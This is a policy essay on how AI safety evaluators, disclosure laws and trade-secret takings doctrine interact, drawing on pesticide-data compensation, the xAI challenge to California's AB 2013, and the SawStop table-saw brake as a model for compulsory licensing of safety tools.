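Rivals can learn from what an evaluator publishes, whether the information makes models safer, more powerful or both. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact intellectual property. But a company worried about its secrets can also refuse access altogether, since no American law requires it to let METR in. An evaluator that insists on publishing everything may therefore get less access and have less to publish. The practical course is for the evaluator and the company to agree before the work starts on what the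 evaluator can always report, such as test results, error rates and the methods used to obtain them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, four days before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

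The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak described being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a message could help an evaluator understand a risk and still break a reasonable rule about confidential information. An outsider would need to know what the researchers passed on, what permission they had and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people who did not work on safety.

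Whoever is right, the safe choice for other employees is to say little if they can lose their jobs over how they talk to an evaluator and cannot tell where the limit lies. As written, Anthropic's October terms with METR handle this better, because they encourage staff to share information with the embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. A written list of what staff may not tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees' jobs.

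### Protection for employees who go to the authorities

The law protects employees who report to public authorities much better than those who talk to private evaluators. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It applies to any individual, so an embedded evaluator could use it too.

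This immunity stops the company from suing over the secret but not from firing the employee. It also applies only to suspected violations of law, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills both gaps. Since January 1, 2026, it has applied to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not stop employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

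Suppose a large developer claims in a published report that its filter stops nearly all requests for help with making chemical weapons, but a safety engineer knows that it missed a third of them in internal tests. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the engineer has reason to suspect a violation and can send the test results to the attorney general. The federal immunity blocks a trade secret lawsuit, and SB 53 forbids retaliation. If the engineer sends the same results to METR or a newspaper, neither protection clearly applies. Because METR is a private organisation, the two provisions might not help in the OpenAI case, even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate.

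Treating authorities differently from evaluators makes sense because an official who receives a secret has legal duties of confidentiality, while almost anyone could claim to be an evaluator. Legislators could reduce the difference by approving particular evaluators and counting reports to them as reports to the government.

The EU Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. A person who needs to reveal a trade secret to report a breach acts lawfully if they meet the directive's conditions. They can usually go public only if the authorities fail to act, the public interest is in imminent danger, or there is a serious obstacle to official reporting.

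### What companies must disclose by law

California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish information about risk. New York's RAISE Act will do the same. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. This code is separate from the one on marking AI-generated content.

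| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The underlying duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2, 2026 |
| Public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
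| Government only | Critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Trade secrets | The company may redact them, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can | Much the same | The company may leave sensitive commercial information out of the public summaries |
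| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's act places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, and use outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, these developers must also summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the act does not require them to involve any. The EU code generally requires independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

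SB 53 lets a company redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published document, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. Nobody has to approve the redactions. The attorney general could seek the full text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to open one.

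None of these rules requires a company to share a safety tool itself. The maker of the poison filter described earlier might have to disclose that it screens requests, how it checks that the screening works and what risk remains. It would not have to publish the filter's code, license the filter to a rival or screen anybody else's requests. European officials may see much more, and the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but only to check compliance.

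The rules can still spread safety knowledge indirectly. A rival that reads a description of a working safeguard learns that such a safeguard is possible, which is often useful to know. This gives a company a motive to describe its best safeguards vaguely.

### A public-interest limit on redactions

While SB 53 was still a bill, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh examined draft laws in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), and found that all of them let trade secrecy prevail over the public's need to understand a risk. Even knowledge of what does not work can qualify as a trade secret. In Hattingh's example, a company has a new testing procedure so simple that a rival could copy it after learning its basic premise. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the tests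 were any good.

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first would bar a company from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still redact it for another valid reason, such as national security. The second would require companies to send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing from the company and considering other ways to inform the public. The final California act contains neither.

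American law on hazardous chemicals similarly lets the government challenge a company's claim to secrecy, and members of the public can petition it to do so. Hattingh also argues that legislators should act early, because companies that come to expect secrecy may have a stronger constitutional claim to compensation later.

The phrase "reasonably informed" is vague. One official might think the public needs only a filter's error rate, and another might want the test questions, whose publication would spoil the test. A company facing a penalty for guessing wrong might publish too much. Hattingh answers that the company makes the first decision, and that the law could list items that always stay secret, such as model weights, and others that companies must always disclose. Such a list would remove most of the vagueness. It should require companies to disclose error rates and the general design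 of a test, since readers need them to judge a safeguard.

A more troubling objection is that the rule might make companies less candid. SB 53 already penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. If officials could also publish awkward passages, staff might stop writing them. For example, the private version of Anthropic's August report included an uncertainty that the public version left out. Such admissions could disappear under the rule, but the present arrangement can keep them from the public. A limited rule would preserve much of the candour by requiring the company's public conclusion to match its private one, including any uncertainty, while keeping the internal discussion confidential.

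### The cost of telling only the government

If public disclosure threatens trade secrets, a company can disclose the information only to the government. The June 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from experts and which helped shape SB 53, argued that confidential disclosure to government puts little burden on companies. This is plausible for information a company already has, such as test results and incident records. Sending it to an official takes some lawyers' time, and rivals learn nothing unless it leaks.

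Leaks are the main weakness of this argument. Suppose a secret is worth $500 million to its owner, and each agency that holds it has a 1% chance per year of leaking it. With three agencies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the expected loss is about $15 million a year. A company with billions in revenue can bear that, but the poison filter cost less than that to build. An agency can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents on the company's premises instead of keeping copies.

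Private evaluators are also at risk of leaks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Companies' fear of leaks is therefore reasonable, but it justifies strict rules on storing secrets more than control over what evaluators conclude.

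California reduces the risk by having companies send the government summaries of their internal risk assessments rather than the full assessments, and by exempting those summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. But an agency with few AI specialists may not notice what a summary omits, and outsiders who might notice cannot read it. The state could hire evaluators to examine the full records and publish their conclusions. Those evaluators would also no longer depend on the company for their fees.

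## Pesticide data, xAI's lawsuit and payment for compelled disclosure

California's SB 53 lets AI companies redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish. A stricter law could require them to disclose those secrets, such as the full method behind a safety filter. The filter's owner would probably object that the state was taking its property for public use without the just compensation required by the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Pesticide makers raised this objection more than forty years ago over safety tests that had cost them millions of dollars. They still have to share those tests, but their rivals have to pay for them.

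### How pesticide makers pay for each other's tests

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States. It submits studies of, for example, whether the chemical causes cancer, kills fish or remains in food. A second company that wants to sell the same chemical could repeat the studies, but that would take years and kill many animals, and the EPA already has the results. But if the second company could rely on the first company's studies for free, every company would prefer to wait for another to do them.

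The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, as Congress amended it in 1978 and later, deals with this problem in stages:

| Stage | How long it lasts | What a rival must do to rely on a study |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Ten years from the first registration of a new active ingredient, or up to 13 if the company also registers enough minor uses, such as on small crops | Get the owner's permission |
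| Compensation | Until 15 years after the owner submitted the study | Offer to pay |
| Free use | From then on | Nothing |

The ten years of exclusive use start when the EPA registers the chemical, and the fifteen years of compensation start when the company submits the study. Suppose a company submits a study in 2026 and the EPA registers the chemical in 2028. Rivals need the company's permission to rely on the study until 2038, and from then until 2041 they can rely on it if they offer to pay. If the EPA demands a further study after registration, the company can get compensation for that study for fifteen years but has no exclusive use of it.

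Once a rival has offered to pay for the owner's data, the EPA can register its product, and the rival can start selling while the two companies negotiate the price. The owner therefore can't use a dispute about money to keep a competitor out of the market. If they fail to agree within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration, and a court can overturn the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A rival that refuses to take part loses its registration, and an owner that refuses loses its right to payment.

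The act gives arbitrators no formula for the price. In 1983 a panel ordered PPG Industries, which had relied on Stauffer Chemical's studies of two weedkillers, to pay Stauffer half of what the studies had cost, plus a royalty on PPG's sales. Half is what each seller would pay in an equal split. The royalty paid for the benefit of starting sales years earlier than if PPG had done its own tests, which the cost of the studies doesn't measure. Stauffer and other companies argued that Congress could not send such disputes to arbitrators with so little review by judges, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985).

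The act also opens the safety studies of registered pesticides to the public. The EPA still keeps manufacturing processes secret and usually withholds the identity of inert ingredients. It may not knowingly give the studies to companies that sell pesticides abroad, because they could use them to register the chemical in a country where they would not have to pay for the data. An American rival gains little from reading a study, because it cannot use the study to get a registration without offering compensation. The act can therefore let the public read the data without destroying the owner's reason to produce them.

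### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on the studies it submitted, challenged these rules. It argued that the EPA took its trade secrets by using the studies to approve rivals' products and by disclosing the studies to the public. The Supreme Court decided the case in 1984.

The court first had to decide whether a trade secret is property. It looked to the law of Missouri, where Monsanto was based, and found that trade secrets share many features with other property. An owner can sell one or put it in a trust, and a bankrupt owner's trustee can claim it for the creditors. The court added that people have long thought of property as including the products of their labour. The central right in a trade secret is the right to exclude others, and disclosure ends that right even if the owner can still use the information.

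*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) reports that legal scholars disputed this part of the decision, but that the Supreme Court still cites it favourably. Patents may have less protection, since a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents.

To decide whether the government had taken this property, the court used three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case about building an office tower above a railway station. They are the economic harm to the owner, the interference with what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The second factor decided Monsanto's case, and the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each study:

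| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law offered then | Was there a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A promise to keep marked trade secrets confidential and not use them for a rival without permission | Yes, if Monsanto's loss exceeded what arbitration paid |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years' exclusive use, then compensation, with public disclosure of safety data | No |

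For the earliest studies, Monsanto relied on a criminal statute that barred federal officials from revealing trade secrets without authority. The court did not treat this general law as a promise to keep pesticide data secret, and it thought a company in such a closely regulated industry should have known the government might use the data it received. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed and would have found that Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy in those years too.

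In the middle years, the government had made an explicit promise, and Monsanto had submitted its studies in reliance on it. Congress could change the rules, but it had to compensate Monsanto for breaking the promise. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and still chose to submit studies in return for the right to sell pesticides. The court required only that the condition be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A company that didn't accept the terms could withhold its data and give up the American market.

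That may not seem like a real choice to a company that earns much of its revenue in the United States. Musser notes that some scholars consider it unconstitutional to make a company surrender property in exchange for a licence. The usual answer is that nobody has a right to sell a poison without showing what it does. That answer is strongest when the data concern the danger that justifies requiring a licence, as they did in Monsanto's case.

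The court also rejected the argument that the scheme served only Monsanto's competitors. Congress could reasonably believe that ending duplicate research would bring cheaper products to market sooner, and the court accepted that as a public use. Even for the studies from the middle years, Monsanto did not get an order to stop the EPA. It had to go through arbitration first and then claim any shortfall from the federal government.

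### Philip Morris v. Reilly

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to tell the state which additives each brand contained, in order of weight. The state could publish these trade secrets without paying the companies if it had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking this could reduce health risks. Philip Morris and other companies sued, and in 2002 the federal appeals court for New England struck the requirement down. According to Musser, this is still the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

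The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Bruce Selya considered publication a per se taking, meaning one that requires payment however good the state's purpose, because publishing a secret destroys its value as a secret. Judge Juan Torruella thought that rule applied only to land, so he weighed the three Penn Central factors instead and still ruled for the companies. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented.

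The difference matters for safety laws. On Selya's view, the state would have to pay even if it proved that a list of additives would save thousands of lives, but on Torruella's, that proof might have changed the result. Torruella objected that Massachusetts had shown only "a possible beneficial effect", which was too little to justify completely destroying valuable secrets.

Massachusetts lost and the EPA mostly won, and the terms they offered companies explain this better than the danger of the products does, since tobacco is at least as dangerous as most pesticides. Pesticide makers got ten years of exclusive use of their data and then payment. Massachusetts offered cigarette makers only permission to go on selling, though they had developed their recipes long before the law existed.

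### xAI's challenge to a Californian law

xAI has applied these cases to AI. It sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to develop their systems. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how many data points there are, whether they include personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. It has no exception for trade secrets, but it exempts systems used solely to help ensure security and integrity, which could cover some safety tools.

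xAI asked a federal court in California to suspend the law until the case was over (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). It argued that its models are only as good as their data, and that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire whatever data they lacked. For instance, a developer training a model on legal documents might gain an advantage from a website that its competitors had overlooked.

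#### The takings claim

xAI makes two versions of the argument. The first is that AB 2013 is a per se taking. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, because the rule removed the farmers' right to exclude people. xAI reasons that the right to exclude is even more important for a trade secret, since a secret consists of little else.

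The second version uses the Penn Central factors. xAI says disclosure would destroy its competitive edge, and that it started developing its models in early 2023, before the bill was introduced in January 2024. It adds that consumers care how well a model performs and can do little with a description of datasets, so its competitors would gain most from disclosure.

California replies that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. An example in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) supports the state. If xAI had invented a clever rule for choosing training data, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information that general to be a trade secret.

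Hattingh is also sceptical of the per se claim, and knows of nobody who has won one over a trade secret. Judge Selya accepted such a claim in the tobacco case, but no other judge in the majority did. On expectations, Hattingh notes that California already makes companies disclose the chemicals in cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. An AI company that started in 2023 could not rely on a long tradition of keeping training data secret.

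The Monsanto decision helps California. xAI says that state and federal trade secret laws led it to expect protection, but in 1984 the Supreme Court did not accept a general secrecy law as a promise. California never told AI companies that it would keep their training data secret, so their position is closer to Monsanto's before 1972 than to Monsanto's when it had an explicit promise.

xAI has a better argument about old models. California can defend disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, much like the pesticide rules after 1978. But a developer that released a model in 2023 can't now decide to stay out of the market to keep its secret, a weakness that Hattingh concedes. California could have avoided the problem by applying the law only to models released after it passed.

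The advocacy group CAIDP, which supports the law, raises a different objection in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It says xAI is claiming as its own secret what it obtained from others, including personal data and copyrighted work. This is a fair moral objection, but it doesn't settle the legal question, since a secret combination of other people's material can qualify as a trade secret.

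#### The free-speech claim

xAI also says the law forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so. States rarely pass that test. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like other information for consumers, and that a less demanding test applies.

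In its appeal, xAI attacked the state's purpose as mere "consumer curiosity", as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute usually defends speakers against the government, but it took California's side. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that promote accurate information about products, because such laws help people make informed decisions.

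The summaries published so far weaken both sides' claims about what is at stake. OpenAI's summary divides its data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. A rival could hardly copy a model from that, and an illustrator couldn't use it to find out whether the company used a particular drawing. So the dispute is about how much more detail California could demand.

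#### The rulings to December 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the ruling on each issue:

| Issue | Judge Bernal's ruling |
|---|---|
| Right to sue | xAI has it, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company |
| Taking | Datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI described AI companies in general and did not show that its own data or methods were distinctive |
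| Free speech | The summaries are probably commercial speech, so intermediate scrutiny applies. xAI has a "distinct possibility" of winning, but is not likely to |
| Vagueness | xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and it is too early to decide the remaining questions |

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI couldn't describe its secrets precisely in public without making them less secret, but that doesn't excuse its vagueness, because courts routinely let companies file the details under seal.

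The judge later paused the case while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court heard the appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and no court has made a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

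A case about drug prices makes xAI's takings claim harder to win. Oregon required drug makers to explain their price increases to a state agency, which could publish trade secrets if the public interest required it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that none of the Penn Central factors supported the industry's challenge. It also declined to treat the rule as a per se taking, according to the court's summary, reproduced by PhRMA (2026), the trade association that brought the case. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception, so drug makers there could not have counted on absolute secrecy.

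xAI distinguishes the two laws by pointing out that Oregon decides case by case whether the public needs a secret, while AB 2013 requires publication every time. That is a real difference. On the other hand, Oregon could publish the secret itself, and California asks only for a summary.

The Supreme Court might still change the rule. In its petition, PhRMA argues that the decision leaves a drug maker with no way ever to bring a takings claim over its secrets. The question for the justices, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of keeping trade secrets. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. A ruling for the drug makers would also help AI companies, though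 they might not need it because AI has only recently become a regulated industry.

### A law that demanded a safety tool's full method

If California required the owner of the poison filter described earlier to publish everything a skilled team would need to rebuild it, the state could no longer argue that it wanted only a summary. The owner could identify the secret, show what it had cost and estimate the loss from publication. Its case would not have the weakness that defeated xAI in March, and the result would depend on the questions that Judge Bernal did not have to answer.

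California would have a stronger public interest in the filter than it has in training data. Hattingh expects laws about catastrophic risk to be more secure against takings claims, partly because they aim to prevent large losses of life. Takings law also lets governments act without paying compensation in some emergencies and gives states more freedom when they protect public health. Musser thinks some AI safety disclosures might qualify. But the state would have to explain why the public needed the whole method. If officials could check the filter in confidence, or rivals could use it without seeing how it works, a court might conclude that publication destroyed more property than necessary.

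Timing would also matter, because the owner of an existing filter invested under the old rules, as Philip Morris did with its recipes. For filters that companies start building after the law passes, California could rely on *Monsanto* and argue that the companies knew the terms. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that argument. The case concerned a programme that made growers surrender part of their raisin crop, and the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, contrasting raisins with dangerous pesticides. A court might compare a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon to pesticides, and one that recommends films to raisins.

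California should also be careful about promising confidentiality. The 1972 promise of secrecy obliged the government to pay Monsanto. If a state tells AI companies that it will keep their filings confidential and later publishes them, it may owe compensation for everything it received in the meantime. Musser recommends that laws requiring companies to submit information state clearly whether and when officials may publish it.

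The safest course is to pay companies for compelled disclosure. Musser suggests letting them claim compensation outside the courts, such as through the arbitration the Supreme Court approved for pesticide data. A court would then be unlikely to strike down the whole law and less likely to second-guess the price. Rivals that use the method could fund the payment, so it need not cost taxpayers much.

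Payment would not resolve a free-speech claim, however. A company paid $1 billion to publish its method could still argue that the state was forcing it to speak. A rule that gave rivals access to a working filter would compel less speech than one requiring a public description of it. Judge Bernal also distinguished between telling the public and reporting to the government, and the Ninth Circuit reviews reporting rules about products less strictly. Both claims therefore give legislators a reason to choose confidential disclosure and access over publication.

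xAI's own arguments support one kind of disclosure. xAI told the court that tests of how well a model performs help consumers more than facts about its data. A company that takes that position can hardly object to publishing how many dangerous requests its filter misses.

### How large a payment has to be

In the earlier example, licence fees made the $10 million filter worth building when free sharing would not have. A second invented example shows how high such fees have to be. A safety tool costs $40 million to develop. It is worth $70 million to its maker if it stays secret, but only $30 million if four rivals can use it for free, in which case the maker would lose $10 million.

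If the five companies that use the tool split the $40 million cost equally, each bears $8 million. The four rivals pay $32 million in total, which raises the maker's return to $62 million. The maker is then $22 million ahead, compared with $30 million under secrecy.

The calculation changes if the tool might not work. Suppose the chance of success is 60%, and a failed tool is worth nothing:

| Arrangement | Return if the tool works | Expected return | After the $40 million cost |
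|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | $70 million | $42 million | $2 million gain |
| Free sharing | $30 million | $18 million | $22 million loss |
| Sharing for $8 million per rival | $62 million | $37.2 million | $2.8 million loss |

Equal cost shares are now too low. The rivals pay only for a tool that works, so the maker alone bears the cost of failure. The fee needs a risk premium. At about $9.2 million per rival, the maker would break even, because

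0.6 × ($30 million + 4 × $9.17 million) ≈ $40 million

At $10 million, the company would do as well as it would under secrecy, so a premium of between 15% and 25% is enough here. The premium would have to be larger if success were less likely or if investors disliked risk.

The fee could instead include the cost of failed projects directly. If three projects in five succeed, companies spend an average of $66.7 million for each success, and a fee of one-fifth of that would be $13.3 million. This would bring the maker an expected gain of $10 million, five times what secrecy offers. Legislators might choose this fee if they wanted more safety tools, but it would be higher than necessary if they only wanted to avoid discouraging research.

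A short period of exclusive use could replace the premium. If the tool stays useful for three years, earns its value evenly over that time, and still brings $8 million from each rival when sharing begins, each month of secrecy is worth about $1.1 million more to the maker than a month of sharing. A little over four months would let the maker break even, and about seven would be worth as much to it as full secrecy. But the rivals' users would go unprotected during those months, which may not be worth it if the tool prevents deaths.

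The example assumes that all four rivals pay. If only two did, at $8 million each, the maker would get back $46 million if the tool worked and, allowing for the chance of failure, could expect $27.6 million. The example also assumes that the fees arrive at once, that everyone knows the chance of success, and that arbitrators can check the cost. The last assumption is fairly safe for a pesticide study, since an outside laboratory often sends an invoice. An AI company would have to say how much of its researchers' time and computing power went into the filter rather than the model, and it would gain by exaggerating.

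### Where AI tools differ from pesticide tests

Pesticide makers pay to rely on existing studies because they cannot register a product without the data, and new studies are expensive. No American law requires an AI company to have a filter that blocks poison recipes. A rival could decline to buy one for $8 million and keep selling an unfiltered model. Legislators who wanted to copy the pesticide system would first have to set a safety standard that companies could not meet without such a tool.

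The EPA also controls how rivals use the data. It knows which studies each registration relies on, so it can require an offer of payment even after the studies are public. An AI developer, however, can build a filter from a published method without asking permission. To get paid, the method's owner would have to find out what its rivals were running on their private servers and prove where the idea came from. An AI regulator that wanted methods published and their owners paid would need the power to inspect those systems or to collect a fee from every developer above a certain size.

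Pesticide studies may also keep their value longer than software. A sound study of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats can still support a registration a decade later, because the chemical hasn't changed. A filter may lose much of its value within months as attackers find new wordings and developers release new models. Ten years of exclusive use would outlast almost any AI tool, and a two-year arbitration might end after the filter was obsolete. A rival would also need updates and help from the engineers who built the filter, so a continuing subscription may be more suitable than a single payment.

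Duplicate work is also less wasteful in AI. A second rat study of the same chemical rarely adds much, but two filters from different teams may fail on different requests. If all five companies in the example relied on the same filter, an attacker who defeated it once could misuse all of their models. A payment rule should therefore let rivals build their own tools, as pesticide law lets companies run their own tests, provided the results meet the same standard.

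## Compulsory licences, from table-saw brakes to vaccine know-how

A law that makes rivals pay for a safety tool works only if they need the tool, so legislators first have to require its use. But requiring a tool that one company owns gives that company great power over its rivals. American regulators faced this problem with a brake for table saws, and they dropped the proposed requirement after considering it for 22 years.

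### A brake that detects fingers

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table. SawStop, a company founded in Oregon in 2000, puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood barely affects the signal, but a finger absorbs part of it, and the drop triggers a spring that pushes an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, and its momentum carries it below the table. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

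Each stop ruins the blade and a brake cartridge that costs about $95. SawStop estimated from its cartridge sales that a stop happens about once every nine years of use. The user has to switch the system off to cut metal or very wet wood, because both conduct electricity.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested the brake by pushing an artificial finger towards the blade at one metre per second. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017) reports cuts 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep. A Bosch saw, which used a small explosive charge to drop the blade out of the way, made cuts 1.9 to 2.5 millimetres deep. All these cuts were shallower than 3.5 millimetres, the depth at which a cut starts to threaten nerves and arteries.

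### Failed licensing talks and lawsuits

SawStop's founders first tried to license the brake to established saw makers. According to Hackaday's *SawStop Bastion of Safety or Patent Troll* (2017), a 2002 draft agreement would have had Ryobi pay 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 8% if the whole industry adopted the brake. For a saw with a $300 wholesale price, the fee would have been $9, rising to $24. Ryobi never signed.

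SawStop later sued its competitors, alleging that saw makers had met in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the technology or none would. The alleged motive was fear of product liability, according to Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015). If one company sold saws with the brake, people injured by other companies' saws could argue that those saws were defective. The allegation resembles the one against American carmakers in 1969. A federal appeals court revived the boycott claim in 2015 but ruled in 2018 that SawStop had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). No court decided whether the companies had made such an agreement.

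The fear of liability was realistic. Abnormal Use's *First Circuit Upholds $1.5 Million Verdict Against Table Saw Manufacturer* describes a 2011 ruling for a man whose hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw. He won even though he had removed the saw's guard.

SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004, after which any licence could help a competitor. Stanley Black & Decker says that SawStop refused to license the technology to Grizzly, another saw maker, from 2002, and to Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* also reports Stanley's complaint that SawStop based the royalty on the price of the whole saw rather than the brake. These are a rival's allegations, but they are compatible with SawStop's account of the earlier talks. SawStop may have offered licences that the saw makers turned down, then refused to grant them once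 it was selling its own saws.

Bosch developed its own system instead. In 2015 SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and banned imports of the Bosch saw in January 2017. The companies settled in 2018 on secret terms, but Bosch did not bring its saw back to the American market.

### Injuries, prices and the proposed rule

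In April 2003 SawStop's founders petitioned the CPSC to require a system like theirs on every table saw. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would have limited cuts to a depth of 3.5 millimetres in a test like the one described above, and let makers choose how to meet that limit.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that blades cause about 49,200 medically treated injuries a year, at a cost to society of $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. Amputations make up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. More than two-thirds of the total cost is for pain and suffering, which the commission valued using jury awards.

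The commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and annual sales to fall by 17% to 50%. It still estimated that the rule would bring a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That range is somewhat too high, because the commission assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of the harm but used the figures for 100% in its final calculation. Correcting this gives about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

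A bigger uncertainty is how many injuries were already being prevented by the improved blade guards that an industry standard has required since 2010. A study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times as high on saws without them. If that is right, the new guards were already preventing many of the injuries that the commission expected the rule to prevent. But the number of injuries had not fallen as the new guards spread, so the commission gave the study little weight.

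### How a mandate raises the price

Suppose a saw maker earns $40 on each saw it sells without the brake, and customers would pay $20 more for a saw with the brake than the brake costs to build. The maker would pay SawStop a royalty of up to $20 per saw, because above that it would earn more by selling saws without the brake. If the law requires the brake, the maker's only alternative is to stop selling saws. It would then pay up to $60, its whole profit on a saw with the brake, so the legal requirement alone triples the royalty SawStop can demand.

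The CPSC did not count royalties as a cost because they move money from one company to another without using up anything of value. That is standard practice, but it leaves out a real cost. If saw makers passed a high royalty on to their customers, more people would keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool, and more would be injured.

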